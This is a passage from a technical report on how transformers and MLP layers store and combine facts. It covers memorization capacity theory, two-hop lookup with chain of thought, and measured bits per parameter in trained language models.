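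The nonlinearity also lets a layer store more facts without increasing $d$. A linear memory has $d^2$ weights, so storing more facts requires longer embeddings. Adding a second linear layer doesn't increase capacity, because the two layers are equivalent to a single $d\times d$ matrix however many units lie between them. With a nonlinear function between the layers, every additional neuron adds capacity. This matters in a transformer, where all layers share the same $d$. However, capacity does not always grow in proportion to the number of parameters. When Liu added a third layer and kept the inputs at ten coordinates, the number of stored bits grew only in proportion to the width, while the number of parameters grew with the square of the width.

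Many keys can also share one answer. With only two possible answers, only $d$ numbers in a linear memory affect the choice, whereas all $md$ entries of $A$ can affect it in a gated layer. Nichani and colleagues trained ReLU layers on facts with only 32 different answers, and the number of stored facts grew in proportion to $md$. The simple recipe of Garcia and colleagues lacks this advantage because it stores the facts in $B$, and only $m$ combinations of the entries of $B$ affect a choice between two answers. Their experiments did not test shared answers, since every key had its own.

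Finally, a nonlinear layer can store answers that depend on a combination of inputs. Suppose Ann was born in London and works in Paris, while Bob was born in Paris and works in London. If attention adds the embeddings of the person and the relation, the keys satisfy

$$(\text{Ann}+\text{born}) + (\text{Bob}+\text{works}) = (\text{Ann}+\text{works}) + (\text{Bob}+\text{born}).$$

The outputs of a linear memory must satisfy the same equation. London must score higher than Paris for both questions on the left and lower for both on the right, so no matrix can produce all four correct answers.

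Squaring the similarity solves the problem. If the four embeddings are orthogonal, two keys have a cosine of 0.5 if they share either the person or the relation, and 0 if they share neither. When the question is where Ann was born, the plain linear rule gives London a weight of $1 + 0$ and Paris a weight of $0.5 + 0.5$, so they tie. With squared similarities, London still has a weight of 1, but Paris has only $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$.

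Nichani and colleagues prove that an MLP layer can store answers for all combinations of $S$ subjects and $R$ relations if $md$ exceeds $SR$ by logarithmic factors. For these combined keys, their theorem also requires at least about as many neurons as there are keys with the same answer, which would be impractical for relations with few answers, such as country of birth. Dugan and colleagues' theorem has no such condition, but it covers only almost all sets of keys, and sums of shared embeddings could be among the exceptions. The example of the table with rows and columns shows that some such sums do work.

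## What theory says about looking facts up and combining them

The memories described so far link one embedding to another. Older theory, dating from the 1960s, treats the simpler problem of how large a network must be to give each of $N$ points whatever label we choose. The network can have far fewer parameters than labels, but the total number of bits in those parameters can't be far below the number of labels. Computing with features takes about as many parameters as storing facts, but a network that can look up every fact individually may still be unable to combine two of them.

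### Labels for arbitrary points

In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many yes-or-no labellings of $N$ points a single threshold neuron can produce. The neuron has one weight for each of its $d$ inputs and outputs yes if the weighted sum is positive, so it divides the space with a plane through the origin. If the points have no special alignment, the count depends only on $N$ and $d$. The neuron can produce every labelling when $N$ is at most $d$, and exactly half of them when $N = 2d$. For large $d$, this fraction drops sharply around $N = 2d$. An approximation in the notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* implies that a neuron with 1,000 inputs can produce 99 per cent of the labellings of 1,900 points, but only 1.5 per cent of those of 2,100 points. Each weight can therefore store about two random yes-or-no labels.

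Eric Baum showed in 1988 that a hidden layer of about $N/d$ threshold neurons can produce every yes/no labelling of $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, provided that no plane contains more than $d$ of the points. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020) describes his construction. Any $d$ points lie on a common plane, so two neurons can mark out a slab around $d$ points labelled yes that is too thin to contain any other point. Each further group of $d$ points labelled yes gets its own slab. If yes is the rarer label, there are at most $N/2$ such points, so $N/(2d)$ slabs with two neurons each are enough.

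Bubeck and colleagues extended this to ReLU neurons and real-valued labels. Four neurons compute a function that is linear inside the slab and zero at all the other points, and a linear function can match any labels at the $d$ points in the slab. A million such labels in 1,000 dimensions therefore take 4,000 neurons. Each neuron has about $d$ weights, so the total number of weights is proportional to $N$.

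These networks would work badly inside a transformer because the slabs are so thin. With a million random points of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, the nearest other point typically lies about $3\times10^{-8}$ from the plane, so a tiny error in the key can move it out of its slab. The weights are also very large. Bubeck and colleagues calculate that for random data their total size is more than $N$ times the smallest possible. If the labels only need to be approximately right, another construction they give comes close to the smallest possible total weight size with about $N/d$ neurons, up to logarithmic factors. They also cite proofs by Amit Daniely that gradient descent stores random labels on random points with about $N/d$ neurons.

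### Fewer weights with more digits

Deep networks can need far fewer parameters. A known limit for ReLU networks implies that storing $N$ arbitrary labels requires at least about $\sqrt N$ parameters. In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) found a network 12 neurons wide and about $\sqrt N$ layers deep that meets this limit up to logarithmic factors.

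The network is a lookup table written into the digits of its weights. Its first layers project every key onto a line, so that each key becomes a single number at least 2 away from all the others. The construction sorts these numbers, divides them into about $\sqrt N$ groups, and stores two very long integers for each group. The first integer's digits encode the keys in the group, and the second's encode their labels in the same order. Given a key, the network selects the two integers for its group and reads the first in blocks of digits. When a block matches the key, the network outputs the corresponding block of the second integer.

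For a million facts with 50,000 possible answers, and 1,000-dimensional keys of length 1 that are at least 1 apart, the formulas give about 4,500 groups of some 220 facts. Each group has an integer of about 11,000 bits for its keys and one of about 3,600 bits for its answers. Across all groups, these integers take up 65 million bits, about four times the minimum set by the counting bound, and most of those bits describe the keys.

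Vardi and colleagues prove that such long weights are unavoidable. A network with $W$ weights of $B$ bits each can be written down in about $W(B + \log W)$ bits, including a record of which neurons each weight connects. This total must be at least about $N$ for $N$ yes-or-no labels, by the counting argument. If the network has $N^{1-\epsilon}$ weights, for any $\epsilon$ between 0 and ½, each weight must therefore have about $N^{\epsilon}$ bits, and a modified construction achieves this up to logarithmic factors. For example, a million labels need about a million bits, which can be stored in a million short weights or in 1,000 weights of 1,000 bits each.

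With weights of 16 or 32 bits, as in ordinary language models, the number of parameters must grow almost in proportion to $N$. Limited depth has a similar effect, since a network with $L$ layers needs about $N/L$ parameters. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether training could find a solution with far fewer than $N$ parameters. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) builds on their theorem to store labels that remain correct under small changes to the input, again with about $\sqrt N$ parameters of about $\sqrt N$ bits each.

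In *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) proved the corresponding result for transformers that assign one label to each of $N$ sequences. A feed-forward network turns every token into a number, chosen so that the average of these numbers identifies the sequence. A single attention layer computes the average, and a second feed-forward network looks up the label as before. This again takes about $\sqrt N$ parameters of about $\sqrt N$ bits each, almost regardless of the sequences' length. If every token in a sequence of length $n$ needs its own label, the number of parameters rises to about $\sqrt{nN}$. They conclude that the bottleneck in this case is the feed-forward network's capacity to store labels, since one attention layer is enough to tell the sequences apart.

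Both theorems require a minimum distance between different inputs. Kajitsuka and Sato note that without it, a network needs at least $(N-1)/2$ parameters, even if its weights have unlimited precision.

Basareh and colleagues compared their trained transformers with this theory. The number of parameters outside the embedding table grew only as $(\log N)^2$, more slowly than the theoretical minimum of $\sqrt N$. The embedding table was trained on the same facts and grew with $N$, so this result does not contradict the theorem.

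### Computing many functions at once

A network can also use its parameters to compute new features from old ones. Computing $F$ pairwise ANDs takes at least about $F\log F$ bits of parameters, or $\sqrt{F\log F}$ neurons, by the Adler and Shavit lower bound from the start of the report. Their construction comes close, with $\sqrt F\log F$ neurons and $F\log^2 F$ parameters. For a million ANDs, ignoring constant factors, the lower bound is about 4,500 neurons and the construction uses 20,000, while representing the results without computing them takes only 20 neurons.

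A table of $F$ facts with $F$ possible answers also takes about $F\log F$ bits. Lookup and computation therefore need about the same number of bits, and one of the problems that Adler and Shavit study is both. In this problem, each of $F$ input features must activate a different one of $F$ output features, just as each country has its own capital. Each feature has a random set of neurons that take the value 1 when it is active. The matrix that links inputs to outputs is an outer-product memory for these sets. A few ReLU layers then turn every value below one half into 0 and every value near 1 into exactly 1.

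This memory has about $F\log^2 F$ parameters, compared with $F\log F$ for the best linear memory with top-1 retrieval. It uses the extra factor of $\log F$ to produce an exact output, although nobody has proved that this factor is necessary.

For ANDs, the construction gives each output its own random set of neurons, which Adler and Shavit call an output channel. Each active input of an AND adds 1 to every neuron in its channel, and each neuron subtracts 1 before applying the ReLU. The neurons therefore output $2 - 1 = 1$ if both inputs are active and 0 if only one is. Channels overlap, so some neurons also respond to other inputs. The next matrix averages over each channel to weaken this noise, and a threshold removes the rest. The method works for inputs that appear in at most $F^{1/4}$ of the ANDs, or about 32 out of a million. Inputs that appear in more need other techniques.

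Adler and Shavit report that later work found output channels in small networks trained by gradient descent. The toy model in *Compressed Computation* (2025), which was trained to compute many ANDs, did not approach the theoretical limits. It had a restricted number of neurons but plenty of parameters.

### Where lookup and computation differ

A lookup starts from one key, but a computation must handle several active features at once. With 1,000 features, a table of the results would need 499,500 rows for pairs and 166 million for triples. Adler and Shavit's network doesn't need such a table, but its guaranteed size grows roughly as $v2^v$ for $v$ active inputs, so going from two active inputs to ten multiplies it by about 1,300.

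Combining facts also requires cleaner output than looking one up. Top-1 retrieval still works when the crosstalk is longer than the stored answer, since only the ranking matters. An AND must reliably distinguish a sum of 2 from a sum of 1, and if its result feeds into another AND, any remaining error is passed on. Adler and Shavit say that an earlier design by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni works for only a single layer because such errors accumulate. Their own network therefore removes the noise before the next step.

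Transformers have a further difficulty because their layers run in a fixed order. To name the boss of Bob's mother, a model must find that the mother is Alice and then look up Alice's boss. If layer 10 stores Alice's boss but the model identifies Alice only in layer 15, it has already passed the layer it needs. A fact that can serve as either the first or the second step may therefore have to be stored twice.

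Computation can require much less storage than lookup. A table of sums for all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, while the rule for adding column by column stays the same however long the numbers are. Facts can also follow rules. If Ann is married to Ben, then Ben is married to Ann, so a network that uses this rule needs to store only one of these facts. Basareh and colleagues found that transformers stored more triples when the data contained symmetric relations like this one, or relations composed of two others.

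The answers to two-hop questions also follow a rule, since two stored facts determine each one. With 10,000 subjects and 10 relations, there are 100,000 facts but a million two-hop questions. Storing all the answers would take ten times as many bits as storing the facts.

### Two hops in a single pass

Ravfogel and colleagues asked how large a transformer must be to answer questions that combine facts. Their model has $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, and each relation arbitrarily links each subject to a different one of the $N$ subjects. A question consists of a subject and $k$ relations to apply in order.

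Their lower bound applies to a transformer that must give the answer at once, without writing down any intermediate steps. Let $W$ be the number of bits in the attention and MLP weights, and $D$ the number of bits in one embedding. Each relation can be any of $N!$ one-to-one assignments, so there are $(N!)^R$ possible sets of facts. Different sets can lead to the same answers for all $k$-hop questions, but no more than $N!$ sets can share the same answers. That leaves at least $(N!)^{R-1}$ different tables of answers. The counting argument then gives

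$$W + (N+R)\,D \;\ge\; (R-1)\,N\log_2(N/e) .$$

For $N = 10{,}000$ and $R = 10$, the right-hand side is about 1.07 million bits. Embeddings of 107 bits each would satisfy this inequality even if the other weights held no information.

A second bound concerns the information available about a single subject. Ravfogel and colleagues pick $p$ subjects whose chains of up to $k$ relations never meet, which makes it possible to choose their answers independently. Each of these subjects has $R^k$ answers, and whatever does not fit into its embedding must be in the weights:

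$$W \;\ge\; p\,\big[R^k(\log_2 N - 1) - D\big] - RD, \qquad p = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{2R^{2k}} \right\rfloor .$$

For $N = 10{,}000$, $R = 10$ and $k = 2$, $p$ is zero and the bound is trivial. With a million subjects, $p$ is 50, and if each embedding has 200 bits, the weights must hold at least 83,000 bits. This minimum is far below the 185 million bits in the facts themselves. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the tradeoff between weights and embeddings as nearly optimal, but they expect the true requirement to exceed this bound for embeddings of intermediate size. At these sizes, the theorem does not rule out a much smaller design than the ones they construct.

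There is still a plausible reason why answering in a single pass should take a lot of resources. A transformer reads embeddings only for the tokens in its input. Alice's name does not appear in the question about Bob's mother, so the model cannot use her embedding, and any facts about her must come from Bob's embedding or from the weights.

Each of the two constructions uses one of these sources. The first construction keeps all the facts in the MLP layers, with one neuron for every pair of a subject and a relation. The first layer finds Alice and the second finds her boss, so each layer needs the whole table, which takes about 100,000 neurons. The embeddings only have to identify the subjects and relations, which takes about 20 coordinates, though this width is not a proven minimum. With longer embeddings, layers that share neurons among facts could probably store the same table in far fewer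 neurons.

The second construction stores every possible answer in the subject's embedding. Bob's embedding would list the answers to all 100 two-step chains that start from him. At 13.3 bits per answer, the list takes about 1,300 coordinates. The relation "mother" selects one block of ten answers, and "boss" then selects one answer from that block. The MLP layers don't need to store any information about individual people, but every additional hop makes the embeddings ten times as long.

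### Writing down the intermediate answer

Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, removes the need for either construction. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can then answer questions with any number of hops, using embeddings of about $R\log_2 N + k$ coordinates, or about 135 in the example.

Each embedding now lists only the ten direct answers for its subject. The model uses Bob's embedding and the relation "mother" to produce the token "Alice". This token becomes part of the input, so the model loads Alice's embedding, which lists her boss. The same layer can then select the boss, because every written token starts a new pass through the network. This solves the problem of layer order, and each fact has to be stored only once.

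The table gives the sizes for 10,000 subjects and 10 relations, ignoring constant factors.

| Construction | Layers | Embedding dimension for 2 hops | Embedding dimension for 4 hops | Neurons per MLP layer for 2 hops | Neurons per MLP layer for 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All facts in every MLP layer | one per hop | 19 | 21 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| All answers in the embeddings | one per hop | 1,330 | 133,000 | 1,330 | 133,000 |
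| Written intermediate answers | 1 | 135 | 137 | 133 | 133 |

Written steps save space because the network stores neither a second copy of the facts nor the answers that follow from them. The facts themselves still take up the same space. The 10,000 embeddings together hold about 1.3 million bits, roughly what 100,000 facts require.

This advantage disappears if the answers follow no rule. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2025) studies transformers whose parameters have a fixed number of digits. It proves that some datasets of $N$ questions and answers require about $N$ parameters, ignoring smaller factors, whether or not the model writes intermediate steps. Chain of thought therefore cannot generally increase the number of unrelated facts a transformer can store, though it can make combining facts much easier.

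## Bits per parameter measured in trained language models

To measure how much a language model stores, researchers train it on random data and divide the information it learns by its number of parameters. The two best-known results are 2 bits per parameter for facts in invented biographies and about 3.6 for random strings of tokens. Other experiments have given figures below 1 bit per parameter, close to the 0.72 of the best linear memory.

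### Turning biographies into bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person is randomly assigned one of 160 million possible names, 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two pronouns. Excluding the name, there are $2.1\times10^{14}$ possible records, so each record takes $\log_2(2.1\times10^{14}) \approx 47.6$ bits. The biographies also mention the city where the person works, but the employer determines this city, so it adds no information.

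Each record becomes six short sentences in random order, such as "She completed her education with a focus on Communications." Every attribute has 50 sentence templates, so the training text repeats the same facts in different wording.

Most words in these sentences reveal nothing about the person. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore add up the model's loss only over the tokens that give the name and the values. For $N$ people and a model with $P$ parameters, the learned bits per parameter are

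$$R = \frac{N}{P}\Big[(\log_2 N_0 - \ell_{\text{name}}) + (\log_2 S_0 - \ell_{\text{values}})\Big],$$

where $N_0$ is the 160 million possible names, $S_0$ is the $2.1\times10^{14}$ possible records, and $\ell_{\text{name}}$ and $\ell_{\text{values}}$ are the average losses per person on the name and on the values, measured in bits.

A model that assigns probability 1 to every correct value has $\ell_{\text{values}} = 0$ and is counted as storing the full 47.6 bits per person, while uniform guessing counts as zero bits. The measure also counts partial knowledge. If a model assigns the correct university a probability of one in ten, its loss on that value is 3.3 bits, compared with 8.2 bits for a uniform guess, so it has learned 4.9 bits.

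Names are counted differently, because even a perfect model cannot predict whose biography comes next. Storing which names exist contributes only $\log_2(N_0/N)$ bits per person. With a million people, that is 7.3 bits, which brings the total to 54.9 bits per person.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, for a closely related dataset, a sum of this kind is a lower bound on the number of bits in the weights, apart from small terms. This extends the counting argument to models that have only partly learned their facts.

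### Two bits after a thousand exposures

Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, using the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter whatever their depth or width, and none stored more than 2.3. When the data contained at most 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it. Storing the facts about a million people therefore takes about 30 million parameters. The peak also stayed at or above 2 bits per parameter when the number of attributes ranged from 1 to 50 and the number of possible values ranged from 10 to 10,000.

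A model might store a fact but be unable to use it outside the sentence where it learned it. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked about the other half. The models answered correctly almost as often as they completed the original sentences correctly, with a noticeable drop only at the limit of their capacity. When every biography had a single fixed wording, the capacity was only slightly lower, but the models could answer hardly any questions.

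With 100 exposures to each fact instead of 1,000, the capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one appearance of a fact in training, so a single pass through a large collection of web pages may include a million exposures to the capital of the United States but only a few to a fact about an obscure person.

Unrelated data can reduce capacity much more than a lack of exposures alone. In one experiment, biographies of 100 million other people made up seven eighths of the training text. Each of these people appeared less than once on average, so the model could learn almost nothing about them. But capacity for the useful biographies, which still had 100 exposures, fell to a twentieth of its value without the unrelated data. Even with 1,000 exposures, it remained a factor of 1.3 below what 100 exposures achieve without that data. Earlier simulations of small associative memories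 showed that storing new facts can overwrite old ones, and the same may happen here.

The damage disappeared when the junk consisted of only 1,000 people repeated many times. It shrank to a factor of two when every useful biography started with a special token. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this token to a web address such as wikipedia.org at the top of a page, because a model can learn from the address that the text below is worth remembering.

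### Rounded weights and sparse models

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 16-bit numbers and then rounded the weights. Rounding to 8 bits left the capacity almost unchanged, so the models used about a quarter of the 8 bits available per weight. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter. A file of a given size therefore holds more knowledge with 8-bit weights than with 4-bit weights, at least when the rounding happens after training. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) describes a similar loss in small pretrained language models. After aggressive rounding, they still write rare words but can no longer define them.

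A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP layer with several smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only one or a few of them. Allen-Zhu and Li's models with 32 experts used 8.8 per cent of their parameters for any one token. Ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and 1.5 times as much after 100. Capacity therefore depends mainly on a model's total number of parameters.

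Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, reports a much larger gap for a 32-expert model, which learned as little as a tenth of what ordinary models learned from 100 exposures. It is therefore uncertain how much worse sparse models are at learning rare facts, but both results suggest that they need more exposures to use their full capacity.

### Transformers and recurrent models

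After 1,000 exposures, network design hardly affected capacity. LLaMA and Mistral, two later designs with gated MLP layers, stored about as much per parameter as GPT-2, which has ungated ones. GPT-2 models without any MLP layers also stored about as much, which shows that attention weights can hold facts too.

Capacity differed between architectures at 100 exposures per fact. LLaMA and Mistral stored up to 1.3 times less than GPT-2, and replacing LLaMA's gated MLP layers with plain ones noticeably improved its capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the gap to gated layers being less stable in training. Removing all MLP layers from GPT-2 reduced its capacity by a factor of more than 1.5, but shrinking them to a quarter of their size had almost no effect.

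Linear-recurrent models replace attention with a fixed-size summary that they update after every token. Allen-Zhu compared three of them (Mamba2, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet) with transformers, again on biographies with 100 exposures. All the models had the same small extra layers for mixing neighbouring tokens, because some recurrent designs already include a similar component and would otherwise have had an advantage. The recurrent models stored about 40 per cent more than the transformers.

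The 40 per cent difference is probably in how fast the models learn. Allen-Zhu chose 100 exposures because differences between designs shrink at 1,000, and regards such comparisons as measuring learning speed with a fixed amount of training. The difference would then matter for moderately rare facts but would be weak evidence of how much each design can hold at most.

### Random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-2 models on strings of random tokens instead of sentences. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token takes 11 bits, so a string takes 704. No string helps to predict another, so a model can do better than chance on a training string only by storing information about it.

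They measure this information through compression. A token that the model gives probability $p$ can be compressed to $-\log_2 p$ bits. If a trained model compresses a string from 704 bits to 204, it has memorised 500 bits of it. As the number of training strings grows, the total memorised across all strings rises and then levels off, and this plateau is the model's capacity. For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters reached 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 complete strings.

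Models of different shapes averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit training and 3.83 with 32-bit training, so doubling the number of bits in each number added only 9 per cent. Models stored less in total when the dataset was very large. One model stored about 20 per cent less than its plateau when trained on 4 million strings, with only about 500 exposures to each, and almost 50 per cent less when trained on 8 million, with about 250 exposures to each. Morris and colleagues expect that longer training would make up the difference.

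In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the test with a model of 2.2 million parameters. The model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The last doubling of training time added only 2 to 4 per cent, so this model's limit is probably close to 4 bits per parameter.

The main experiments used LoRA adapters, which are small sets of new weights trained on top of a frozen model. Adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, and those on MLP layers stored about 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size on attention layers. When training could also adjust the overall scale of the output scores, adapters on a randomly initialised model stored slightly more than adapters on a pretrained one, so the frozen model did not need any knowledge of language.

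### When the capacity is full

Memorised bits are harder to count in real text, because a model can compress a passage using general patterns of English as well as what it has memorised of that passage. Morris and colleagues separate the two with a reference model trained on much more text. Suppose a passage takes 704 bits to encode without any model, 200 with the reference model and 150 with the model under test. Of the 554 bits the tested model saves, the 50 it saves beyond the reference model count as memorisation of the passage, and the other 504 count as generalisation. If the tested model needs more bits than the reference model, its memorisation of the passage is counted as zero.

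They applied this method to models trained on deduplicated 64-token passages of web text. With little data, the models memorised nearly everything. The models' predictions of new text became worse just before the information in the data exceeded their capacity, then improved as memorisation of individual passages declined, a pattern known as double descent.

Morris and colleagues suggest that a full model can lower its loss further only by sharing information between passages, which leads it to general patterns. The timing fits this explanation but does not rule out others. Models trained on the largest datasets could still complete some training passages word for word, but this came from generalisation, since they completed unseen passages at nearly the same rate.

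### Counting whole facts

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, measured capacity in facts instead of bits. They trained models of up to 500 million parameters on records of real companies and on triples from Wikidata, a public database. They counted a fact as known only if the model reproduced its value exactly, and defined capacity as the largest number of facts a model could be trained on while still knowing at least 95 per cent of them.

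Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters outside the embeddings. It also rose with the number of passes through the data, quickly at first, and levelled off at about 1,000 passes. With fewer than 35 passes, the models could hardly memorise any set to this standard.

From these results, Lu and colleagues estimate that a model would need a trillion parameters to memorise all 15 billion Wikidata triples in 100 passes, or 67 parameters per triple. If each triple takes 15 to 50 bits, the model would store 0.2 to 0.75 bits per parameter. The estimate assumes that their linear fit holds for models at least 2,000 times larger than any they trained.

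Models in these experiments did not save much space when facts followed from one another. When a model learned both who runs a company and which company that person runs, the two facts took as much space as unrelated facts. Better training might change this, because Basareh and colleagues found that symmetric relations saved no space when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, but did save space when they also tuned settings such as weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training.

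### Why the figures differ

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.785 bits per parameter, one of the lowest figures. They trained transformers with roughly 6,000 to 21,000 parameters to assign one of 115 random labels to random four-token strings. The table compares this result with the other measurements, and its last row is the rough conversion above.

| Study | Training data | Credit for partial knowledge | Bits per parameter |
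|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | random strings | yes | 3.95 |
| Morris and colleagues | random strings | yes | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Liu, two-layer MLP | random vectors with one of 10 labels | yes | 2.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues, embeddings included | random triples | no | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | biographies | yes | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | biographies | yes | 1 |
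| Song and Ye | random strings with one of 115 labels | yes | 0.8 |
| Lu and colleagues, 100 passes | Wikidata triples | no | 0.2 to 0.75 |

Training time accounts for part of the spread, because any experiment that stops early will underestimate the capacity. Song and Ye found that the time a model needs to memorise random labels grows exponentially with the share of its capacity that they fill. By their formula, filling a tenth of the capacity takes 37 passes through the data and filling half takes about 3,100. Larger models memorise the same data faster because it fills a smaller share of their capacity. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports the same trend for random binary sequences, which its large models could memorise after seeing them once.

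More exposures alone would probably not raise the figure for facts from 2 bits per parameter to 3.6. Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures and tuned the training far more thoroughly than the earlier studies, yet they measured between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter on their six largest datasets. But they required every fact to be right, and a model with a few errors might hold more.

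The type of data is a likely reason for the remaining gap. The first two tokens of a random string nearly always distinguish it from 35,700 others, and the model can then produce the other 62 in order. In a biography, the model must be able to retrieve each fact separately, for any combination of name, attribute and wording, and each fact contains only about 8 bits on average. None of the experiments isolates this effect.

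Song and Ye's low figure probably reflects their training settings, which they chose to match their main experiments on arithmetic. They used weight decay at least 50 times as strong as Allen-Zhu and Li's, and dropout that switched off a random fifth of the values in the MLP layers at each training step. Both make memorising harder. Song and Ye present the figure as the amount their models stored under these settings and do not claim that it is an upper limit.

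The activation function also affects capacity. Liu's MLP stored more with SiLU (a smooth variant of ReLU) or squared ReLU than with ordinary ReLU. In theory, higher powers of ReLU should store even more, but they made training unstable. Numerical precision explains little of the spread in measured capacity, since Song and Ye used 32-bit numbers and still measured less than 1 bit per parameter.

The figures also depend on which parameters are counted. Allen-Zhu and Li leave out the embeddings of tokens that never occur in the biographies, so the smallest standard GPT-2 model counts as 88 million parameters instead of 124 million. Including the unused embeddings would lower 2 bits per parameter to 1.4. Lu and colleagues leave out all embeddings. Whether facts stored in embeddings should count is part of a dispute about how wide a transformer needs to be.

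### Seven billion parameters and Wikipedia

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. That is enough for the records of 294 million invented people, not counting their names. At 15.6 bits per fact, as in the earlier example, the model can store about 900 million facts if each appears 1,000 times in training, or 450 million if each appears 100 times.

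Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that such a model could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English-language textbooks combined. They put Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words and the textbooks at no more than 16 billion, and believe that these 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than 0.7 bits per word.

The paper's invented biographies allow a rough check of this claim. The printed sample has 54 words and contains 47.6 bits besides the name, or about 0.9 bits per word. At this density, Wikipedia would contain 4 billion bits and would fit easily, even at 1 bit per parameter. Wikipedia and the textbooks together would contain 18 billion bits and would not fit. Repeated and guessable facts in real texts lower these totals, but encyclopedia articles are less wordy than the invented biographies, which raises them. The claim is therefore plausible for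 Wikipedia and uncertain for the textbooks.

A model with enough capacity to store Wikipedia may still not learn all of it, because the calculation assumes that every fact has hundreds of exposures and that the model has little else to store. In the experiment where seven eighths of the training data was junk, capacity after 100 exposures fell to about 0.05 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters would store 350 million bits, less than a tenth of the estimate for Wikipedia.

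### From random facts to ordinary text

Language models train on far more text than they could memorise. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about one bit for every 500 tokens. The same weights must also hold grammar, word meanings and everything else that helps predict text, and the controlled experiments do not show what share remains for facts.

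Comparisons between designs seem to carry over better than the absolute numbers. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text. At every size, gated linear attention with the extra mixing layers averaged higher than transformers on 13 tests of knowledge and common sense. This fits the recurrent models' lead on biographies, but the tests do not measure bits, so they cannot confirm the 40 per cent figure. The same recurrent models were worse than transformers at finding a birth year in a text of only 500 tokens, so their advantage does not extend to information in the prompt.

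*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter to link the facts a closed model can recall to its undisclosed size. The range alone is not enough to estimate that size, because a model that uses a tenth of its capacity for facts could recall as many as a model one-tenth its size that stores nothing else.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that the quality of factual recall rises with the logarithm of parameter count in 16 pretrained models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Mixture-of-experts models fitted this trend when measured by their total parameters. A logarithmic rise is compatible with a storage capacity that grows linearly with size. If the frequency of facts follows Zipf's law with an exponent of 1 and a model stores the most frequent facts first, a model with ten times the capacity stores ten times as many facts. But the additional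 facts are so rare that the share of questions the model can answer grows only with the logarithm of its size.

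## Experiments in which the embeddings hold the facts

Most of the capacity theory so far treats embeddings as random and fixed. Nichani and colleagues justify this by noting that the rest of the network also uses the same embeddings for other purposes. But language models train their embeddings along with all their other weights, so the embedding table has $d$ adjustable numbers for every token and can store facts itself. In two sets of experiments from 2026, the embedding table stored nearly all the facts.

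### An embedding that lists its subject's answers

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can store all $NR$ facts about $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, with $N$ possible answers. The transformer uses embeddings with $6R\log_2 N + 1$ coordinates and an MLP whose width also grows as $R\log N$.

The construction gives each answer a code of $6\log_2 N$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$. A subject's embedding consists of the codes for its $R$ answers, one after another, followed by a 0. The embedding of relation $j$ is zero except for its last entry, which is $j$. Attention adds the two embeddings, so the MLP receives the codes for all $R$ answers and the number $j$ of the answer it has to return.

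The MLP then erases every code except the right one. For the code in position $\ell$, it computes a penalty $p = 2|\ell - j|$, which is 0 for the right code and at least 2 for all others. It replaces each entry $v$ of the code with

$$\text{ReLU}(v - p) - \text{ReLU}(-v - p).$$

If $p = 0$, this equals $v$. If $p$ is 2 or more, both terms are zero because $v$ is $\pm1$. Summing the results over all positions leaves the code for the right answer.

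The embeddings hold all the facts, so this MLP would work for any other table of the same size. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, each embedding has 1,153 coordinates and uses 72 one-bit entries for every answer, although 12 bits would be enough. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the total number of parameters as similar to that of earlier constructions.

### What training finds

To see whether training finds such a solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. A width of 128 was enough for up to 16 relations. When they froze the subjects' embeddings at random values, 16 relations required a width of 512.

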